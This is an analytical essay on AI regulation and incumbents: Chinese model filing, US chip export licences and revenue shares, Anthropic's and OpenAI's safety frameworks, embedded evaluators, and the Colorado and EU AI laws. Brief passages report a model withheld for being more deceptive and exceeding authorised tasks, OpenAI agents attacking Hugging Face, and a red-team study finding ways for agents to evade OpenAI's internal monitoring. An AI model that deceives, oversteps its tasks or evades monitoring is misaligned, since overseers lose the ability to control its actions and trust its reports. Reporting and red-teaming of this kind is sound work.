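Since August 2023, companies in China have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This is formally a filing, but officials test the model, and in practice the company has to wait for clearance. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The first of the standard's risk categories covers content that violates "core socialist values".

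The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. With so many services filed, the filing requirement does little to protect any provider from competition with the others. It may protect them all from foreign competition, but American developers such as OpenAI don't offer their chatbots in mainland China anyway, so the requirement's effect is hard to isolate.

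This regime has lasted because the state wants control over political content and companies cannot vote out the officials who enforce it, not because of incumbents' profits. Companies did get lighter duties than the regulator first proposed. A draft from April 2023 would have made providers responsible for the truth of their training data and outputs. The final text required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted models that companies develop but do not offer to the public. Industry influence may explain these changes, but the government was also worried about falling behind the United States.

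### Export licences for AI chips

US export licensing for advanced AI chips has turned Nvidia, which makes most of them, into a powerful opponent. The licensing keeps Nvidia out of China and leaves the customers there to Huawei, rather than keeping Nvidia's rivals out of a market. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

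American AI developers gain from the controls because their Chinese competitors get fewer chips. Anthropic has consistently supported strict controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backs three bills in Congress meant to restrain China. Here too, commercial interest and a sincere concern about security favor the same policy.

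In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the licensing system to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" let 18 allied countries buy chips freely, capped sales to about 120 others and continued to block sales to China and similar countries. Nvidia called the rule misguided, while Anthropic supported it and asked for tighter limits on the middle group. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Nvidia's lobbying may not have been decisive, since the new administration was negotiating large chip sales to Gulf states that week.

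Policy towards China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it asked Nvidia and AMD for 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to some Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. Huang told House committees in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

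A share of export revenue can lead a government to approve sales it would otherwise refuse. Suppose that a chip sells for $30,000, and that officials value the sale's benefit to American industry at $5,000 and its harm to national security at $10,000. Without a share of the revenue, they should refuse the licence. A 15% share adds $4,500, which still isn't enough. A 25% share adds $7,500, and the sale now looks worthwhile, although the chip is as dangerous as before. A 50% share would add even more if the sale took place, but Huang testified that Nvidia could hardly make a profit at that rate.

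The revenue share gives the government a reason to keep the licence requirement, since it would have nothing to charge for otherwise, and a reason to approve more applications. In this it resembles a company that wants to keep the barrier and cut the duties. The government is still better off refusing licences for chips that officials consider dangerous enough.

The sums are too small to dominate national policy. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s. If Nvidia delivered them all at the illustrative price of $30,000 each, the government would receive about $4.4 billion, less than 0.1% of a year's federal revenue. But an official may care more about announcing a successful deal than about the budget. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the export control bureau had pressed staff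 to speed up approvals. The motive could have been the revenue, the president's wishes or Nvidia's influence.

Other evidence shows that officials are still willing to refuse export requests. Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the government approved 879,868, about 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The recipients included Tencent and Alibaba, both on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits. At the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a preceding 18-month enforcement gap that may have let such subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips, though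 Trump officials dispute that the gap existed.

Few of the approved chips have reached China. Chinese officials first blocked H200 imports, then allowed only small quantities. In the quarter Nvidia reported in August 2026, these sales made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue. BigGo Finance reports that the US government has tightened its controls since mid-November, including on data centres in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. So far, the revenue share has loosened controls on one generation of chips but has not stopped the government from tightening them elsewhere. A better test will come if China allows large shipments and the US government begins to collect billions.

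### The Amodei proposal and the reply to it

On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to give the government powers close to licensing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on using AI to build more powerful AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. Under such a power, a developer may go ahead unless the government acts, as under the drug law of 1938.

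Other laboratory heads want limits too, though not necessarily these. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was no way forward without regulation.

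Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". His main argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, and arithmetic supports it. A cost of $30 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion and 30% for one that earns $100 million. The effect on smaller developers depends on the compute threshold at which the rules apply. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10^27, as EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, a developer nearly three years behind the frontier would exceed the bill's threshold.

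A slowdown could also protect the leader's position. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, though he accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern may be genuine. A fixed wait after each model, like the one Amodei proposes, roughly preserves the order of the companies. OpenAI's thresholds would let followers catch up while the leader proved its safeguards. Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability lets small companies enter the market freely and pay only if they cause harm.

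Amodei's best reply is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. One that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so even companies that would all prefer a slower race need a law to bind them. Anthropic has already accepted some of this disadvantage. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The proposal also has terms that a company seeking only protection would probably leave out. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not shield a company from lawsuits. On this view, liability alone is too weak. In the worst cases, a company could not pay for the damage because it would exceed everything the company owns.

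The draft bill gives the charge more support than the essay does. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also reports that companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves, that the department could never set standards for them, and that the bill would displace state laws such as SB 53. It compares the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft.

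The bill's light duties and shield against stricter state laws fit the theory of what an incumbent should want. But the bill created no licence, and so no closed list of competitors, and cheap evaluators would make entry easier. An incumbent trying to raise rivals' costs would have wanted the opposite. Hashim instead explains the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from arbitrary government power after the executive branch had targeted it. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. Its head of federal affairs added, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft left out newer ideas from Amodei's September essay on pacing. The November proposal was considerably tougher. Once Congress has a text to amend, it should become clear whether Anthropic will lobby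 as hard for those terms as it did for the earlier ones.

Support from the largest companies has not yet produced a law. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Eleven weeks later, they had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed nothing. According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Incumbents who can't get a regime enacted may also be unable to preserve one, although blocking a repeal usually takes less influence than passing a bill.

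Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A higher threshold or a revenue test would limit them to those companies and answer most of his objection about fixed costs, but it would also remove the protection that is supposed to make incumbents loyal. In the earlier example, the barrier would be worth nothing to them and the duties would still cost 60. The frontier companies might still support the rule because it would restrain their rivals, as in the game between two developers. But that support would depend on each company trusting its rivals to comply, and it could collapse if a strong foreign developer were outside the rule.

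## Company safety frameworks

Frontier companies can also write rules for themselves and hope that their rivals follow. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. No regulator enforced it, and the company could change it at will. But Anthropic designed the policy to gain support over time, so it is a useful test of whether a voluntary rule can reinforce itself.

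### How the policy was meant to spread

The policy consisted of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and defined only the early levels in detail. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

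Anthropic (2026) later explained how it had expected this to work. Inside the company, a safeguard required before a launch would get more attention than one that was only desirable. Other companies would publish similar policies, which would become industry standards or inform laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade companies and governments to act together. It hoped governments would be helping to coordinate the safeguards by the time they became too demanding for one company.

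If each step had worked, the policy would have become easier to keep, because restraint puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals are under the same restraint. Amodei describes one way to put pressure on rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates say this.

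The internal requirement seems to have worked at first. To meet ASL-3, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built filters, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy drove the work. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders of any kind. The earlier text had exempted only those working for a state. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of people getting around the filters, not a few employees stealing the model.

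Rivals did publish similar policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks within months, and thirteen organisations had them by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Imitation was probably not the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones that February. The deadline explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does, although the example may have influenced what they wrote.

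California, New York and the EU's code of practice came to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic had hoped that the thresholds would later produce agreement about the risks and that governments would take over the demanding safeguards, but neither happened.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer committed it to pausing alone. It gave three reasons:

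- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. The US government was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
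- One company could not meet the higher requirements by itself. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The new policy also makes a collective action argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic gave up the promise before it had required the company to pause.

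In Greif and Laitin's terms, the old policy partly undermined itself. Its requirements became stricter as models improved, so building better models made the policy more expensive to keep. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company cited this perverse incentive to justify the change. The shift in federal politics also put pressure on the policy, but the policy had not caused that shift.

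Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. The old policy would eventually have required it to protect its models against theft by states, but this is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

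By July, four minor versions had followed. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.1 made clear that the company remained free to pause, and version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, approve outside reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must see unredacted Risk Reports, but required the company to disclose where it had redacted the public ones. None restored the commitment to pause, and Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as current on 2 December.

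Anthropic has carried out at least some of its new duties. It published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that in October the company met a testing goal almost three months early. The goal was to find as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. This shows that the company can keep promises it chose because they were achievable, which the old promise to pause was not.

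### Whether it broke a promise

Many critics think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old commitments and that breaking them made future coordination between laboratories and with governments harder. He quotes the original policy, which committed Anthropic to pausing development or holding back releases if its safety procedures fell behind. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Both think announcing the change was better than keeping up the pretence. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, but thinks people should still hold Anthropic to account for it.

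Critics are right that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the substance of the company's commitment, though defenders can point out that the commitment was always conditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 the policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. But that exception applied only when a rival was moving ahead with weaker safeguards, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. The May 2025 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) also still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

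The retreat could affect other companies' promises too. In the worked example with two developers, complying made sense for each only if it was at least 60% confident that the other would comply. If the company best known for restraint revises its promise when keeping it starts to look like a disadvantage, its rivals have less reason for that confidence, and everyone has less reason to trust its next promise.

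Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. They also value the Risk Reports because these cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry most that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for safety work. They add that if the problem is collective action, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

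### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI had loosened its own framework ten months earlier. It had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and even "critical" ones if a rival had already released something similar.

The relevant clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, applies if a rival develops or releases a system with high or critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but it must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that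 they are.

Williams and colleagues found six companies whose frameworks, as of October 2025, compared risk with competitors' models or appeared to:

| Company | Provision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones; would then press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Could lower safeguards under the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security |
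| Meta | Rated a model critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The usual justification for relaxing safeguards to match a rival's is that strict ones achieve little if an attacker can use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because the attacker may not know about the riskier model or may get more help from using both together. Harm from accidents also grows with the number of users. If two unsafe models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

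But a clause of this kind can also deter a rival from dropping its safeguards. In the earlier game, a developer gets 3 if both keep their safeguards, 5 if it alone drops them, and 1 if both drop them. If one company promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, its rival will drop its own, because it then gets 5 in every period instead of 3. If the first company instead responds in kind, the rival keeps its safeguards as long as its discount factor is at least 0.5, as before.

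The clause deters a rival only if the rival would lose from a general weakening. A company that is behind might expect 3.5 a period from an unrestrained race, because it would have a chance to catch up, and only 3 from mutual restraint. The clause won't deter that company, whatever its discount factor. It still helps the company that uses it, which gets 1 a period instead of the −3 it would get by complying alone. A company can therefore have good reason to want such a clause even when the clause only spreads the weakening.

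The clauses that let a company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct are poor deterrents. Under OpenAI's clause, the company "could" respond but does not commit to doing so. A rival can keep profiting while OpenAI confirms its conduct, and it would keep some of its advantage afterward because OpenAI promises to stay more protective. The clause also does not commit OpenAI to raising its safeguards again if the rival does. These terms limit the damage if OpenAI uses the clause, but they also give a rival less reason to fear it.

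How far a weakening spreads depends on what triggers the clauses. If six companies each match the weakest of the others, one company that weakens its safeguards will lead the other five to do the same. A mistake can have the same effect, and mistakes are likely because companies often cannot see one another's safeguards. Suppose each company has an independent 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a rival has weaker safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 26% in one year and 60% over three. Once that company lowers its own safeguards, the others can lower theirs in response, and they would be right that a rival has weaker safeguards. If each company instead waited until three of its five rivals had weakened, one or two defectors would not cause any others to follow.

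Safety frameworks can also weaken gradually. If six companies each make five changes, and each change raises total risk by 2%, the 30 changes together raise it by 81%, although each one looked small at the time. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards and allowed the company to lower them. Its current policy mostly works in the other direction, starting from weaker safeguards and waiting for competitors to act before strengthening them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their standard and delay its own work until it can. If every company adopted that clause, strict safeguards across the industry would be stable, but so would weak ones, because a single holdout would release all the others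 from the obligation. Under a separate clause, if Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### What the law locks in

California's SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law did not prevent this because it lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic had also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so it could revise its more ambitious policy without changing that one.

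OpenAI has divided its commitments in a similar way. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May for California's law and the EU's code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. As written, the Frontier Governance Framework is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in two places.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no clause about rivals, OpenAI does not deploy a model until the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI had removed this risk from its voluntary framework in April 2025, saying it would handle it through terms of service and monitoring. OpenAI probably included it again because the EU's code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

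Both provisions are weaker than they look. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, partly by "holistic judgment". It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no capability tiers for it, and still expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The law seems to have led OpenAI to address manipulation again after dropping it, but not to restore much testing.

Breaking a published framework can now lead to a fine, though the maximum varies widely. Suppose a company that earns $30 billion a year could increase its revenue by 5% for six weeks, or about $173 million, by releasing a model before its framework allows. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the decision. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $900 million, enough to deter the company if it saw at least a 19% chance of paying in full. But the EU would have to establish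 that the company had breached the AI Act, because a breach of the company's own framework would not be enough.

Other consequences could matter more than California's penalties. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies. It also seeks an injunction, which could restrict how the company works. Williams and colleagues argue that a company that weakens its safeguards may also be more exposed to claims for damages, because it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm after it had acknowledged the risk and guarded against it.

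If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out, its lawyers also have a reason to promise less in legally binding documents. The split between legal and voluntary documents is consistent with this, although companies also need separate documents because laws define risks differently. SB 53 reduces the problem a little by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

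Writing safety frameworks into law has made their procedures more durable than their commitments. OpenAI must now explain material changes to its framework publicly and review it every year, and its legal department oversees the updates. The legal staff have a stake in keeping this process going, but much less of a stake in any particular safeguard.

### Restraint that cost something

A framework is better judged by whether a company withholds a model it would rather release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble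 keeping to its authorised tasks.

This is good evidence that internal standards can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that a published commitment did. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI was under scrutiny two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The delay was also short, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in November.

The framework still permits OpenAI to release models that it rates "Critical" for cyber capability, with safeguards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI later rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", according to the UK AI Security Institute, and released them with safeguards. OpenAI's original limit applied to the risk remaining after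 safeguards, so these releases would have broken it only if that risk was above medium.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is another case. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident had triggered the delay and that the company might extend it in January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Its written safety framework may have contributed to the delay. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a brief Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, says that Anthropic had activated part of the framework shortly before its stock market listing.

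Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, which is some evidence against the view that slowing down unilaterally is ruinous. It is weaker evidence about a long pause, or about a company that is already behind. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a much stronger model to develop the next one, well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks probably isn't enough.

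### The evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. These groups also publish independently, but they agree on the scope of their work with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

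METR has already shown some independence by publishing unfavorable findings about a company that hosted its testing. In October it released *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on three weeks of testing by one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

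Evaluators who take no money from a company still depend on it for access. No law requires either company to admit them, and an evaluator that loses access loses much of what makes its work valuable. Anthropic's own policy addresses this danger for reviewers of its Risk Reports. It bars them from having a financial interest in the company and says they should not be teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. An evaluator with other funders and other work could meet that test, but a firm that depends on assessments of frontier companies for its income could not.

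The evaluators could also help rivals keep their promises to each other. METR works inside both companies, so it may be able to see whether each is keeping its safeguards. That could reveal breaches sooner and prevent some false alarms. But confidentiality rules may stop it from telling one company what it has learned about the other, and public reports will help only if they are detailed enough for a rival to rely on.

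The evaluators are a small but well-informed constituency. A law requiring companies to admit them, such as the one Amodei proposes, would give them work and security. The White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. For now, the evaluators can defend the frameworks mainly by publishing what they find, and the companies they report on can still end their access.

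## AI statutes that were repealed, delayed or kept

Colorado's legislators replaced their AI Act in two weeks, even though statutes should be harder to weaken than safety frameworks, which companies can rewrite quickly without a legislative majority. The legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). The EU took seven months to postpone part of its AI Act, while California and New York have kept their laws on frontier developers. The four laws differ in who pays for them, who gains and when, how long companies had to prepare, and who can change them.

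### Colorado

Colorado's original law, SB 24-205, covered companies that develop or use AI to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It required them to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Depending on their role, companies also had to assess the impact of their systems, run a risk-management programme, notify the people affected and report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

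Business groups opposed Colorado's AI bill before it was signed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis on 7 May 2024 to veto it. Polis signed it ten days later, "with reservations". He told legislators that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. A week after the signing, groups representing thousands of Colorado companies thanked him in a joint letter for sharing their concerns. The letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), complained that legislators had left most of those concerns unaddressed. Opponents therefore knew that the governor wanted the law changed, and they had more than 20 months to seek changes before it took effect.

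The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. An attempt to amend them failed in spring 2025, and Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again. Several rival bills failed, and legislators agreed only to delay the start to 30 June 2026. In October Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in mid-March. The legislature adopted it nearly verbatim as SB 26-189, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The new law replaced the original and moved the start to 1 January 2027. It had support from both parties, and its lead sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the original.

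The law therefore had to get through three legislative sessions before anyone could benefit from it. If opponents have a 30% chance of gutting a law in each session, it has a 70% chance of surviving one session intact and a 34% chance of surviving three. In 2025, opponents could win a delay but had no replacement that a majority would accept. The extra time allowed the working group to give them one, which Jacobs and Weaver would recognise as the growth of an alternative.

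On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the original law, arguing among other things that it violated free speech. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved this on 27 April, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

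Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) lists xAI's lawsuit among the reasons for the rewrite. The lawsuit cannot explain much of the new statute's content, because the working group had published its proposal about three weeks before xAI sued. It may explain why legislators passed the rewrite in May after failing twice. However, federal pressure predated the lawsuit, since President Trump's December 2025 executive order had already singled out Colorado's law.

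| Original Act | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Removed; general discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Removed |
| Notice that a company uses AI in a decision | Kept, with more freedom over the form |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Kept, due within 30 days |
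| Correction of wrong data | Kept, only after an unfavourable decision |
| Appeal to a human | Kept as a right to human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Kept, usually with 60 days to fix a violation first |

The surviving duties give individuals something they can use, such as an explanation for a rejected job application. Legislators removed duties that would have operated mostly inside companies, where few people would notice them. Congress similarly repealed some of the Affordable Care Act's taxes and kept its subsidies. A simpler explanation for which duties survived is that notices cost less than impact assessments. The rights are also narrower than the table suggests, because the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*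 (2026).

Colorado's original law never operated, so no one had received a notice or won an appeal under it, and no one could defend it from experience. For the same reason, it did not undermine itself in Greif and Laitin's sense. The costs that companies expected were enough to bring it down. Many companies had probably set up compliance procedures for the June start, but unlike DuPont's investment in substitutes for CFCs, those procedures would have earned nothing if the law had survived.

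Pressure continued after the concessions. In October 2026 Weiser's department published draft rules for the new law and said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. Crenshaw also objected to the draft's presumption that an AI tool influenced a decision whenever a human reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

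The new law may also take effect without being enforced. The April court order covers any replacement passed in the same session, and it bars Weiser from acting on violations that occur up to two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The docket showed no such request by 16 November. Davis Wright Tremaine had expected one by 11 June, but the order seems to give xAI 28 days after the final rules are adopted. The state must adopt those rules by 1 January, so xAI could file as late as 29 January.

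### The European Union

The EU's high-risk duties also fall on companies across the economy. They cover AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The duties were due to apply to the first group from 2 August 2026 and to the second a year later.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to its *Timeline*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the delayed duties would have applied. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

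Legislators also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system is not meant for this can comply by taking adequate precautions. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. This fits Wilson's account of how an unorganised public wins protection after a scandal. The ban may also have made the whole package easier to vote for.

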